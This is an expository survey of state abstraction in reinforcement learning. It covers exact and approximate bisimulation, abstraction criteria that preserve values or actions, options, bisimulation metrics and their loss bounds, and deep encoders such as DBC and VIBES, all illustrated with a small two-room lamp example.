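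In other cases no choice of weights helps. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, describe an undiscounted problem with two actions, "solid" and "dashed", and four states defined by two binary variables, X and Y. When X = 0, solid gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state with X = 1 where both actions give 3. Dashed gives 1 and leads to the other state with X = 1, where solid gives 0 and dashed gives 1. Any action taken when X = 1 ends the episode. So solid is optimal when X = 0 and dashed is optimal when X = 1, whatever Y is.

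An agent that ignores Y sees both actions lead from X = 0 to the same state. The dashed action's immediate reward is higher by 1, so the agent prefers it and collects a total reward of 2 instead of 3. The distinctions that are enough to represent the best policy may not be enough to learn it, a point Jong and Stone credit to Andrew McCallum, whose 1995 dissertation dealt with agents that select what to perceive.

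### Learning over the blocks

So far the agent has had a merged model to plan with. Q-learning does without a model. The agent keeps an estimate for each block and action, and after each step it updates the estimate for the block x it was in and the action a it took:

$$Q(x,a) \leftarrow Q(x,a) + \alpha\Big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(x',a') - Q(x,a)\Big]$$

Here r is the reward the agent received, x′ is the block it reached, and α is a step size between 0 and 1. The weight of each state in a block is now how often the agent takes the action there.

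| What the blocks preserve | Planning over the blocks | Q-learning over the blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Model | optimal | converges, optimal |
| Q for every policy | optimal | converges, optimal |
| Optimal Q | optimal | converges, optimal |
| Best action and its value | optimal | optimal choices, but the estimates may not converge |
| Best action alone | can fail | can converge to the wrong policy |

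Under the first three criteria every state in a block has the same true Q\*, so it doesn't matter which of them the agent visits most. *Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* (2019) relies on this result for a robot learning to handle objects, and shows that the robot's way of restricting what it sees preserves Q\*, so Q-learning converges to the right values. The experimenters couldn't compare this with a version without abstraction because that version quickly ran out of memory.

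When the lamp resident merges the two lamp-on cases under the fourth criterion, the true value of Press is still 9.1 in the kitchen and 10 in the bedroom. The estimate for the merged block drifts between these values depending on where the resident has been pressing lately, and it may never settle if the resident keeps changing its habits. Walsh and colleagues report that the estimates converge if the agent's behaviour is fixed. The resulting choices are optimal whether or not the estimates settle. In this example, the estimate for Press should stay below the 10 for Move as long as the resident sometimes presses in the kitchen.

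An agent could instead use its experience to learn a model of the blocks. Starre, Loog and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations*, noticed that existing guarantees for learning a model did not carry over to this case, even though separate guarantees existed for planning with an abstraction. This is because the agent's state within a block can depend on how it got there, so its observations of that block are not independent samples.

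### Keeping the difference between actions

To choose between two actions, an agent needs to know which is better and perhaps by how much, but not how good either is on its own. *Decision-Centered Abstractions via Orthogonal Estimation of Difference-of-Q Functions* (Cao and Zhou, 2024) defines an abstraction that preserves only the differences in Q between actions. It deals with decisions that people have to improve using past records, where experimenting would be too costly or dangerous, such as when to discharge a patient from hospital. How urgently a patient needs another day there depends on how much that day would change the risk of readmission, not on how high the risk already is.

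Suppose the lamp resident also receives a reward of 1 on every sunny step, whatever it does, and cannot influence the weather. Sunshine raises the values of Move and Press equally, so the difference between them does not depend on the weather. The first four criteria all still require the resident to track the weather, because its rewards and values depend on it.

Without the weather, Cao and Zhou's criterion does not let the resident merge any states. With the lamp on, the value of Move minus the value of Press is 0.9 in the kitchen and 0 in the bedroom. With the lamp off, it is −1.71 in the kitchen and 0.81 in the bedroom. These numbers are all different, so the resident needs four blocks, one more than it needs to preserve the best action and its value. The criterion therefore lies between preserving Q\* and preserving the best action alone, but it is neither stricter nor looser than the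 fourth criterion.

They prove that preserving only the differences between action values does not guarantee good planning over the blocks either. Jong and Stone's example shows why if the solid action's reward in the better state with X = 1 is changed from 3 to 2. The dashed action is then better by 1 in both states with X = 1, so an agent that preserves only differences may merge them, and it makes the same mistake as before when X = 0. Cao and Zhou avoid the problem by using the full state to estimate future values. They use the smaller description only for the differences, which also measure how much the agent loses by choosing the wrong action.

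### Abstractions for a single policy

An agent evaluating one particular policy can drop still more. Suppose the lamp resident always moves. The lamp then never changes, so each state is worth 10 if the lamp is on and 0 if it is off. Two blocks are enough, one for lamp on and one for lamp off, although this division does not preserve the model when Press is available.

But the resident can't use these two blocks to find a better policy. To tell whether pressing once would be an improvement, it needs the value of each action under the policy of always moving. The values of Move and Press are 10 and 1 in the kitchen with the lamp on, 10 and 10 in the bedroom with the lamp on, 0 and 9 in the dark kitchen, and 0 and 0 in the dark bedroom. All four pairs are different, so the resident needs four blocks again. It can now see that pressing in the dark kitchen would be worth 9.

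Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Return-Based Contrastive Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, group combinations of a state and an action instead of states. They merge two combinations if the discounted total of future rewards has the same probability distribution in both under a given policy. The house has sixteen combinations. A bisimulation reduces them to eight, four blocks with two actions each, but under the policy of always moving the only possible totals are 10, 9, 1 and 0, which leaves four groups. Liu and colleagues prove that their method never needs more groups than the coarsest bisimulation has combinations of block and action. Their theory sorts the totals into K equal intervals, which limits the error in any action value to the full range of totals divided by K. Their practical algorithm needs no K and instead cuts the agent's recorded experience into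 segments with similar totals, then learns to tell whether two combinations come from the same segment. The groups depend on the policy, so an agent that is still improving has to keep revising them.

The information an agent's model must keep can also depend on how someone evaluates the policy. Hao and colleagues study how to predict the results of a new policy from data collected under an old one. One method reweights each recorded history by how much more or less likely the new policy was to take the recorded actions. Suppose the old policy treats a random half of all patients, and the new one treats everyone over 65 and a random half of the rest. The ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's then depends only on the action and on whether the patient is over 65. Hao and colleagues show that the method remains valid if the abstraction preserves these ratios, so the analyst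 can discard everything else about the patients, even facts that affect their recovery. The method still needs the recorded rewards, and its estimates can become very noisy for long histories. An analyst who estimates action values instead needs an abstraction that preserves those values, which may depend on many other facts.

### Finding out what can be ignored

An agent can use the rewards and transitions alone to find a partition that preserves the model. But to apply the looser criteria, which group states that share an optimal value or a best action, it generally has to solve the problem first, and by then it has little use for the abstraction. Walsh and colleagues call the time needed "admittedly daunting" and justify it by reusing the abstraction in later, similar problems.

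An agent can instead learn the distinctions along with the policy. McCallum proposed that an agent should separate two situations only if doing so helps it obtain reward, not merely because they look different. He called this a *utile distinction*. Walsh and colleagues place this idea under the fourth criterion, preserving the best action and its value. Abel describes McCallum's U-Tree algorithm, which uses statistical tests to decide which facts to include in a tree that represents the state.

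Jong and Stone work with the fifth criterion. They call a set of facts *policy irrelevant* in a situation if, with all other facts held fixed, some action is best whatever values the set takes. Policy irrelevance is hard to detect from experience because a learner can find a good policy long before its value estimates are accurate. In one run of Q-learning on their four-state example, two actions that were both worth 3 had estimates of 3.00 and 2.60, which would have made Y look relevant if taken at face value.

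They therefore ran Q-learning 25 times and tested statistically whether some action was at least as good as the others for every value of Y. For the two values of X, the p-values were 0.367 and 0.731, far above the 0.05 below which they declared a fact relevant. When they tested X instead, the p-values were 0.001 and 0.000. A second method, which simulates many models consistent with the data, needed less experience but more computation.

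Testing facts one at a time can mislead. If an environment displays the same important fact twice, the agent can ignore either copy as long as it can see the other, but it cannot ignore both. Jong and Stone therefore test larger sets of facts before dropping several together.

They also used a simulated taxi with 500 states, made up of 25 positions, five possible places for the passenger and four destinations. Until the passenger is on board, the destination doesn't affect what the taxi should do, but it does affect how long the whole trip will probably take, and so the value of the taxi's state. An agent that preserves the best action and its value may therefore have to keep track of the destination from the start, while one that preserves only the best action can ignore it until the pickup. The second agent can treat more states as the same, but to do so safely it needs some protection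 against the failures described above.

### Letting multi-step actions carry the detail

Jong and Stone protect the agent by confining the abstraction to *options*, which are actions that can last several steps. An option consists of the states where it can start, a rule for when it stops, and a policy to follow in between. In their method, this policy ignores the facts that seem irrelevant, but the agent still sees the full state when it decides whether to start the option. If ignoring those facts is harmful in some states, the option brings less reward there and the agent learns not to choose it. The option also has a 1% chance of stopping at each step, so the agent can't get stuck in a bad one.

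*Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions* (Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues, 2020) reverses this arrangement. The agent sees only its current block when it chooses an option, but the option's policy can respond to every detail of the state. Each option starts in one block and ends when the agent leaves it.

For the lamp resident, two blocks are then enough, one for each room, even though this partition fails all five criteria. In the kitchen, the option is "turn the lamp on if it is off, then leave". In the bedroom, it is "leave if the lamp is off, otherwise stay and press the radio switch". The resident can choose between these options without considering the lamp, and its behaviour is optimal from all eight states. It still needs the information about the lamp, though, because the options use it, and whoever designs or learns them has to take it into account.

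Abel and colleagues give four conditions under which such a combination keeps a near-optimal policy available. Each of the first three requires at least one available option in a block to be similar, in a particular respect, to the *optimal option*, which follows an optimal policy until it leaves the block. The loss is how far the value of the best policy the agent can express falls short of the optimal value, measured at the starting state where the gap is largest. In the table, |S| is the number of original states and R_max is the largest possible reward.

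| What has to be similar | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| The value of using the option and acting optimally afterwards, within ε_Q | ε_Q / (1 − γ) |
| The option's total reward, within ε_R, and its discounted chances of ending in each state, within ε_T | (ε_R + \|S\| ε_T R_max) / (1 − γ)² |
| The chance of ending in each state after each number of steps, within τ (only for problems of reaching a goal) | τγ\|S\| / (1 − γ)² |
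| The rewards and transitions of the original and abstract models, within ε_r and ε_p, so that they form an approximate homomorphism | (2 / (1 − γ)) × (ε_r + γR_max ε_p / (2(1 − γ))) |

With γ = 0.9, for example, an error of 0.1 in the first condition causes a loss of at most 1. If all the errors are zero, so is the loss. None of these bounds includes a separate penalty for a coarse partition, because the options can compensate for it. Good options may be harder to find, though, when blocks are large and varied.

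Abel and colleagues also prove a condition that every successful combination must meet. If the loss is at most η, every state must have some option available in its block whose value is within η of the optimal option's. A single state where all the options are bad therefore rules out a near-optimal policy.

They tested the approach on a grid of four rooms, with one block per room. When each room had one option chosen to meet the first condition, a Q-learning agent had nothing left to choose, so it found a near-optimal policy even with the smallest budget of experience, 100 samples. With randomly chosen options, it failed even with a million samples. Adding more good options per room made it do worse on the same budget, because it had more choices to try, but it approached the optimum as the budget grew.

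## What happens when states are only nearly alike?

All the criteria so far require merged states to agree exactly on something, such as their rewards, transition probabilities or action values. States in real environments rarely do. Suppose the kitchen switch in the two-room house sometimes sticks. The lamp resident tests it 100 times with the radio off, and it works 90 times. With the radio on, it works 91 times out of 100, a difference that could easily be chance. If the resident puts 0.90 and 0.91 into its model, the minimization algorithm separates K00 from K01 and K10 from K11, because Press now changes the lamp with different probabilities. Move leads to these states from the bedroom, so the bedroom blocks split too, and the resident ends up with eight blocks instead of four.

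Even an infinitesimally small change in a probability can stop two states from being bisimilar, as *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) notes. Probabilities estimated from data are also highly unlikely to match exactly, according to *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019). Criteria looser than bisimulation can have the same problem. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2016) describes a randomly generated MDP with 100 states and three actions in which no two states had identical optimal action values, so an abstraction that preserved those values exactly would still have needed 100 blocks.

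### Merging within a tolerance

The simplest remedy is to allow small differences. *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (Dean, Givan and Leach, 2013; first published in 1997) calls a partition *ε-homogeneous* if any two states in a block have rewards within ε of each other and, for every action, their probabilities of moving into each block are also within ε. With ε = 0, this is the condition for a bisimulation. With ε = 0.01, the lamp resident's states form four blocks again.

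The resident then has to plan with blocks whose members differ. Dean and colleagues record the range across the members rather than averaging them, so pressing in the dark kitchen lights the lamp with a probability between 0.90 and 0.91. The resident plans once with the least favourable values in every range and once with the most favourable. With a discount factor of 0.9, the dark kitchen is worth 8.901 in the pessimistic plan and 8.912 in the optimistic one, and the true values of K00 and K01 must lie between these two. An agent that follows the pessimistic plan in the original environment will get at least the pessimistic value.

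### A distance between states

A tolerance ignores a difference just below ε and forbids a merger when the difference is just above it. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first published in 2004, instead measure how far apart two states are. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, write their *bisimulation metric* as

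$$d(s,t) = \max_a \Big\{\, |r(s,a) - r(t,a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P(\cdot \mid t,a)\big) \Big\}$$

Here P(· | s, a) is the probability distribution over next states, and W_d is the *Wasserstein distance* between two such distributions. If we picture the probability of each next state as a pile of earth on that state, the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to rearrange the piles for s into the piles for t, where moving an amount m from state u to state v takes m × d(u, v) work. For example, if s leads to X with probability 0.9 and to Y with probability 0.1, while t leads to them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, we have to move 0.1 from X to Y, which takes 0.1 × d(X, Y) work. The difference in probabilities therefore matters little if X and Y are much alike.

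The distance d appears on both sides of the equation, so Ferns and colleagues compute it by repetition. They start with a distance of zero between all states, and each round puts the current distances into the right-hand side to get new ones. After the first round, the distance between two states is the largest difference in their immediate rewards. Each later round adds differences in rewards one step further ahead. The changes shrink by a factor of γ each round, and the distances approach a *fixed point*, a set of distances that another round would leave unchanged. At the fixed point, two states are at distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar.

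If we scale the distances so that none exceeds 1, then 44 rounds are enough to compute them to within 0.01 when γ = 0.9. But each round compares every pair of states under every action, and doubling the number of states multiplies the theoretical upper limit on the work by more than sixteen.

The metric limits how much two states can differ in value:

$$|V^*(s) - V^*(t)| \le d(s,t)$$

We can prove this by induction on the number of steps left. Suppose the limit holds for an agent with n steps left. Moving a unit of probability from u to v then changes the agent's expected future value by at most d(u, v), so the expected values after the next step differ by at most the Wasserstein distance. Discounting this and adding the difference in immediate rewards gives at most d(s, t), so the limit also holds with n + 1 steps left.

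This limit can be much larger than the true difference in value. In the house with the sticking switch, K10 and K11 are both worth 10, because the resident can leave the switch alone, and K00 and K01 differ in value by only about 0.011. Yet the metric puts each pair 0.83 apart. The metric is based on the action that separates the two states most, which here is to keep pressing the kitchen switch. Each press adds a 1% chance that the lamp ends up on in one case and off in the other, which the metric counts as the largest possible difference, 10. With γ = 0.99, the distance rises to about 50 out of a possible 100, while K00 and K01 differ in value by only about 0.012. Tao and colleagues also find that error bounds from the standard metric are loose when the discount factor is large, and they derive tighter ones.

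### Leaving out actions the agent never takes

Castro removes the worst case by fixing a policy π. Write r^π(s) for the average reward in state s under that policy, and P^π(· | s) for the distribution over next states. The distance becomes

$$d^{\pi}(s,t) = |r^{\pi}(s) - r^{\pi}(t)| + \gamma\, W_{d^{\pi}}\big(P^{\pi}(\cdot \mid s),\, P^{\pi}(\cdot \mid t)\big)$$

and it limits the difference in value under π in the same way. Suppose the lamp resident follows an optimal policy, so that it presses the kitchen switch only when the lamp is off. Then K10 and K11 are at distance zero, and K00 and K01 are about 0.011 apart, which is exactly their difference in value. As with Liu and colleagues' groups, an agent that is still learning has to keep updating these distances. (Castro also trained neural networks to estimate both kinds of distance, since the exact calculation needs a list of all the states.)

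The single-policy version also ignores the names of actions. Castro gives an example of two states that have the same optimal value, but the best action is *a* in one and *b* in the other. With γ = 0.9, the original metric sets the distance between them equal to that value. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden, in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, keep all the actions but compare each action in one state with the most similar action in the other. This is an approximate form of the renaming that Ravindran and Barto allow. The resulting distance is never larger than the original and is still an upper bound on the difference in optimal value. On a cross-shaped grid with a reward at the centre, their method quickly reduced 25 cells to six or seven groups, close to the natural division by distance from the centre.

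### What a merger can cost

A difference in value between two states is not yet the loss from merging them. The loss depends on how well the agent does in the original environment when it plans over the blocks. Abel and colleagues consider rewards between 0 and 1 and merge states only if their optimal action values are within ε for every action. They show that the agent then loses at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

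from any state. Their proof has three steps:

1. Averaging over a block introduces an error of at most ε, and planning repeats this error at every later step. An action value in the merged model is therefore wrong by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which is ε/(1 − γ).
2. The merged model may overrate one action by that much and underrate the best action by as much, so a single wrong choice costs at most 2ε/(1 − γ).
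3. The agent may make such a choice at every step, which divides the limit by 1 − γ again.

For ε = 0.01, the formula gives these figures:

| Discount factor | Largest possible value | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the formula allows a loss of twice the largest possible value, so it guarantees nothing. It is informative only when ε is below (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.05 for γ = 0.9 and 0.005 for γ = 0.99.

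Abel and colleagues' experiments, all with γ = 0.95, lost much less value than these limits allow. In a taxi problem with 626 states, a tolerance between 0.02 and 0.025 reduced the number of states without losing any value, though at 0.02 the formula would allow a loss of 16 out of 20. Above 0.025 the value fell sharply. Abel and colleagues explain that the taxi earns its reward by completing a task, so it earns nothing once the blocks omit something it needs for that task. In the random MDP, where many policies are nearly optimal, the value declined smoothly as the tolerance grew.

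Abel and colleagues also give a limit on the value lost by merging states whose rewards and transitions are within ε of each other, but it grows with the number of states. For the house with the sticking switch, with ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 146, although no value can exceed 10 and the lamp resident in fact loses no value from the merger.

Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, show how small differences in many transitions can add up. Suppose state X leads to one of 100 rooms with equal probability, and state Y leads to one of 100 other rooms. The rooms' rewards differ enough that no two rooms can share a block. The rooms reached from X lead on to a large reward at every step, and those reached from Y lead to no further reward. The chances of reaching any one block from X and from Y differ by at most 0.01, so a tolerance of 0.01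 allows the agent to merge X and Y. An agent choosing between them then sees no difference, and may miss almost all the reward it could have earned.

The recommended approach is to add up the differences over all blocks, which gives 2 for X and Y, and apply the tolerance to the total. Regardless of the number of states, the loss is then at most 2εV_max/(1 − γ), where V_max is the largest possible value.

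### More than one coarsest partition

Suppose three states have rewards of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, whatever the action, and every action leads to each of them with equal probability. The states then differ only in their rewards. With a tolerance of 0.5, the agent cannot put all three in one block, because 0 and 0.8 are too far apart. It can merge the 0.4 state with either the 0 state or the 0.8 state. Both partitions have two blocks, and neither refines the other. They are also equally accurate, because each merged state's reward is 0.2 away from its block's average in both cases.

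The earlier proof that there is only one coarsest partition relied on merging all states connected by a chain of links. This works for exact equality, because if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. Here the chain runs from 0 to 0.4 to 0.8, and its ends differ by more than the tolerance. Two agents with the same reward and dynamics can therefore reach different coarsest partitions when they accept a tolerance, and both partitions can be correct.

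Even-Dar and Mansour measure the tolerance from a representative of each block instead of between every two members. The state with reward 0.4 could then represent all three states, but with rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1.6, the same choice between partitions arises again.

Dean and colleagues show that transition probabilities can also create such choices. When their algorithm splits a block, it may have several equally coarse ways to do so, and which is best can depend on later splits elsewhere. It chooses arbitrarily, so it may not find the smallest partition.

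The bisimulation metric has this problem only when the agent turns its distances into blocks. Ferns and colleagues form blocks by picking seed states and grouping each with the states within ε of it. In the three-state example, the distances are the differences in reward. Starting from the state with reward 0 gives one of the two partitions above, starting from 0.8 gives the other, and starting from 0.4 puts all three states in one block.

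An agent could also give up blocks and only record which pairs of states are similar. States can form blocks only if A is similar to C whenever A is similar to B and B is similar to C. Spork and colleagues study Markov chains whose states have labels instead of rewards. They show that combining all the approximate bisimulations of a given kind always yields another of that kind without this requirement, but may not with it.

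Finding a smallest partition is also hard. Even-Dar and Mansour prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether an ε-homogeneous partition with at most K blocks exists. Unlike Dean and Givan's earlier hardness result, which concerned states described by logical formulas, this one holds even when the agent has a full table of the states, a case in which exact minimization is efficient.

Even-Dar and Mansour's proof starts from the known hard problem of dividing points in space into K groups so that no two points in a group are more than ε apart. They turn each point into a state and each of its coordinates into the reward for one action. Every action leads to all states with equal probability, so the difficulty comes from the rewards alone. They also give an efficient algorithm with a weaker guarantee. For 100 states, it returns either an exact model at most 20 times larger than the smallest approximate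 one, or a model no larger than the smallest approximate one but with ten times the tolerance.

### Larger rewards, finer groups

With a fixed tolerance, the scale of the rewards can change the partition, although raising the lamp resident's reward from 1 to 100 did not change it under the exact standard. If we double the rewards in the three-state example to 0, 0.8 and 1.6, all the differences exceed the tolerance of 0.5, and the agent needs three blocks. If we halve them to 0, 0.2 and 0.4, one block is enough. The best policy is the same in all three versions, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which action is best.

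The units of reward are arguably arbitrary, and both Ferns et al. and Abel et al. rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so doubling every reward changes nothing. Whether this is appropriate depends on why the agent tolerates errors. If it does so because every extra block uses memory or time, and doubling the rewards doesn't change how much, then it has reason to make finer distinctions when the rewards are larger.

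Even after rescaling, the relative sizes of the rewards matter. Suppose we add a fourth state with a reward of 8 to the original example, and every action leads to each of the four states with equal probability. Rescaling turns the rewards into 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 1, so with a tolerance of 0.5 the agent can merge the first three states, even though their original rewards haven't changed.

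## Do trained systems and people keep only what their goals require?

The theory of abstraction identifies which distinctions an agent can drop without losing reward, but it doesn't imply that the agent will drop them. A lamp resident that keeps all eight states of the house earns the same reward as one that keeps four, so its reward alone gives it no reason to forget the radio. If a real agent forgets such details, there must be another cause, such as limited memory, scarce experience or a designer who trained it to forget.

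In many experiments, researchers have deliberately designed programs to ignore whatever their reward doesn't depend on. These programs show that an agent can learn a representation that omits such details, and sometimes benefit from it, but they can't show that having a goal is enough to produce one. Testing that requires agents that nobody trained to ignore anything.

Most of the artificial systems are neural networks, which have no list of states to sort into blocks. The first part of the network, the *encoder*, turns an observation such as a camera image into a list of numbers, the *representation*. Two observations are effectively in the same block if the encoder gives them the same numbers, and nearly so if the numbers are similar.

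### Training an encoder to ignore the background

A common way to train an encoder is to have a second network reconstruct the image from the representation. The encoder then has to keep everything in the image, including the background. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, trained the encoder to match the bisimulation metric instead. For each pair of observations, their method uses the differences in reward and in what follows to estimate a distance, then adjusts the encoder until the two representations are that far apart. Two images that differ only in the background should then have the same representation.

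The method, deep bisimulation for control (DBC), outperformed the earlier methods in tests on simulated robots with natural videos playing behind them. In a driving task seen from the driver's seat, it learned to ignore clouds, weather and the time of day. Many later studies use DBC as a point of comparison.

An encoder trained in this way has to keep more than the facts that the reward directly depends on. In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) give the example of Cart Pole, in which an agent moves a cart to balance a pole on it. The reward depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but to predict future rewards the agent also needs to know how fast both are changing. They prove that, under certain assumptions about cause and effect, an agent gets a model-irrelevance abstraction if it keeps the facts that the reward directly depends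 on and every fact that directly or indirectly influences them. The lamp resident had to keep track of the room for the same reason.

They also point out that an agent may not be able to find the smallest such set of facts from a single environment. A dishwashing robot that has only worked in one kitchen has never seen the wallpaper change, so it can't learn from experience that the wallpaper doesn't matter. Their method therefore compares several environments that have the same dynamics and reward but look different.

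### Two faults in the usual metric

DBC and its successors use distances that, like Castro's, compare states only under the agent's current policy. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, point out that such a metric may fail to ignore irrelevant details if the policy responds to them, even when the policy is optimal. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 0.9 now or a reward of 1 on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9 the two are worth the same, so an agent that chooses between them by the colour of the sky is still optimal. But the rewards then arrive at different times under blue and grey skies, so the metric separates states that differ only in the sky's colour, and an encoder trained on it learns to represent that colour.

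The metric can also assign zero distance to states that an agent needs to tell apart. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two states in which the policy picks one of two actions at random. In the first state, action 0 gives a reward of 0 and action 1 gives 1. In the second, action 0 gives 0 and action 2 gives 1. The average reward is 0.5 in both states, and what follows is the same, so the distance between them is zero. An agent that merged them could not learn to take action 1 in the first and action 2 in the second.

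They solve this by comparing every possible reward in one state with every possible reward in the other and averaging the differences, which puts the two states at least 0.5 apart. They also let the relative weight of immediate rewards and later differences vary during training. They report better policies when they add both changes to two existing methods.

But the new distance also puts the first state at least 0.5 away from an exact copy of itself, because the agent may receive 0 in one and 1 in the other. Two images of the same situation with different backgrounds therefore can't be at distance zero while the policy is random in this way. An older method called MICo has the same property, and Luo and colleagues suggest that this is why it filtered out relatively little noise in their tests.

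### Collapse when rewards are rare

All these metrics get their scale from differences in reward. In 2021 Mete Kemertas and Tristan Aumentado-Armstrong proved a limit on the largest distance between any two states, which Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, restate as

$$\max_{s,t}\, d^{\pi}(s,t) \;\le\; \frac{c_R}{1-c_T}\,\max_{s,t}\,\big|r^{\pi}(s)-r^{\pi}(t)\big|$$

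Here c_R and c_T are the weights that the metric gives to the difference in immediate rewards and to the difference in what follows. With c_R = 1 and c_T = 0.9, no distance can be more than ten times the largest difference in reward. The first step adds at most that difference, the maximum for each later step is 0.9 times the maximum for the step before, and these maximums sum to ten times the difference.

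If the agent has never received a reward, the limit is zero. An encoder trained to match the metric then gives every observation the same numbers, which researchers call *collapse*. The representation can nearly collapse even after the agent has found a reward. Suppose the policy reaches a single reward of 1 after 50 steps from one state and never reaches it from another. With a discount factor of 0.9, these states are only about 0.005 apart, a difference that a network's ordinary errors can easily hide. With a discount factor of 0.99, they are about 0.6 apart.

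If a robot has seen only zero rewards, a collapsed representation is correct for the rewards it has seen. The indifferent resident of the house, which never receives a reward, also has all eight states in a single block, and the robot has no evidence that its own reward is any different. But the robot does have a reward to find, and it will struggle to find it if every place it visits looks the same. An abstraction fitted to the rewards an agent has received so far may therefore be useless for finding others.

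Liang and colleagues prevent the collapse by replacing the actual rewards in the metric with predicted ones. A network predicts a bell curve of possible rewards for each state and action, and the method samples a reward from that curve. Two draws from the same bell curve with standard deviation σ differ by 2σ/√π on average, or about 1.13σ. Since σ has a fixed positive minimum, the distances cannot all shrink to zero.

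When there are no rewards and the predictor's uncertainty is the same everywhere, this randomness separates all pairs of states by about the same amount. That keeps the representation from collapsing but doesn't show which states are alike. More useful differences can appear once the agent has found a reward, because the network learns to predict the total reward over several steps, which is higher near the reward than far from it. Liang and colleagues also use the distances to give the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, in a form that in theory leaves the best policy unchanged. They report better exploration than recent methods on simulated robot arms and in mazes.

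### How much the metric contributes

Methods such as DBC usually combine the metric with other training objectives, so a good score doesn't show that the metric was responsible. Luo and colleagues compared five metric-based methods with two simpler ones on simulated robots. In 20 tasks the agent received measurements such as joint angles, mixed with random numbers. In 14 others it received images with backgrounds that were plain or filled with natural photographs, videos or random pixels. The study covered 370 combinations of task and noise type.

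The simpler methods were soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains its encoder only to help it earn reward, and DeepMDP, which also trains the encoder to predict the next reward and the encoder's representation of the next state. These two predictions correspond to the two conditions for a bisimulation, but DeepMDP doesn't measure distances between states.

Both simpler methods did reasonably well throughout, and DBC had the lowest scores overall. A metric-based method called SimSR was best on most tasks with measurements, and another called RAP on most tasks with images. The table gives average scores, out of a possible 1,000, on four of the tasks with measurements. The second number in each cell is the score after adding *layer normalisation*, a standard step that rescales the numbers in the representation to a common range. (SimSR already has a normalisation step of its own.)

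| Task | SAC | DeepMDP | DBC | SimSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger, turn (hard) | 178 / 496 | 168 / 926 | 98 / 96 | 885 / 917 |
| Walker, run | 635 / 535 | 348 / 776 | 24 / 343 | 761 / 762 |
| Quadruped, run | 234 / 484 | 381 / 891 | 220 / 291 | 847 / 833 |
| Hopper, hop | 0 / 12 | 31 / 195 | 0 / 6 | 234 / 207 |

With normalisation as the only change, DeepMDP did about as well as SimSR, so a comparison without that change would have wrongly attributed the effect of normalisation to the metric.

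To see what an encoder ignores, Luo and colleagues also measured its representations directly. They took an observation, a second observation of the same situation with different noise, and a third from a situation chosen at random. If P is the average distance between the first and second representations, and N the average distance between the first and third, the *denoising factor* is

$$\frac{N-P}{N+P}$$

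It is 1 if the noise doesn't affect the representation, and 0 if changing the noise moves the representation as far as changing the situation does. For example, it is 0.5 when P = 1 and N = 3.

They then trained a separate encoder using the metric alone, while a SAC agent collected the data. This encoder filtered out some of the noise, but less than one trained only to predict its own next representation. Adding the metric to that prediction task generally brought no improvement, and adding reward prediction brought little.

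So the most effective filter in this comparison hardly used the reward. That makes sense because the random numbers were new at every step and therefore unpredictable, and an encoder that has to predict its own next output does better without them. The same training would not remove the radio from the lamp resident's representation, because the radio is perfectly predictable.

The backgrounds in the image tasks are similarly limited as evidence about goals. They change regardless of what the robot does, and hardly any task for the robot would depend on them. An agent that ignores them could be ignoring what is irrelevant to its own goal or what is irrelevant to nearly every goal. To tell which, experimenters need something like the radio, which the agent can control and which would matter to an agent with a different reward.

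The study also weakens some earlier evidence. Most previous work had used black-and-white videos as backgrounds, which were not much harder for SAC and DeepMDP than a plain background. Random pixels were the hardest. When the agents were trained with one fixed photograph in the background and tested with another, all the methods did poorly, though they did better with new videos. Luo and colleagues suggest that a still image provides too little variation to learn from, as with the dishwashing robot's wallpaper.

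### Keeping enough, and then running out of room

*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes VIBES, a method that doesn't use distances. It is a version of Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. Dreamer normally trains its encoder to reconstruct images. VIBES instead trains the encoder to produce a representation that predicts the reward, and that predicts the next representation as accurately as a second network can from the agent's entire history. If the second network predicts better, the encoder must have dropped something useful, and training pushes the encoder to restore it.

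These requirements ensure that the encoder keeps enough information, but they don't make it drop any. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that a representation that recorded the whole history would satisfy both. The pressure to drop details comes from limited capacity, because the representation has a fixed number of components, its overall size cannot grow, and the encoder adds a fixed amount of random noise. Their mathematical results don't cover this pressure, so whether VIBES ignores distractions has to be tested by experiment.

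They tested it on six simulated robot tasks in which videos played behind the robot, the robot changed colour and the camera moved. The test videos were new to the agent.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 |
| VIBES without the rival network | 606 |
| HRSSM, the best earlier method | 599 |
| VIBES with image reconstruction instead | 417 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 |
| DBC | 68 |

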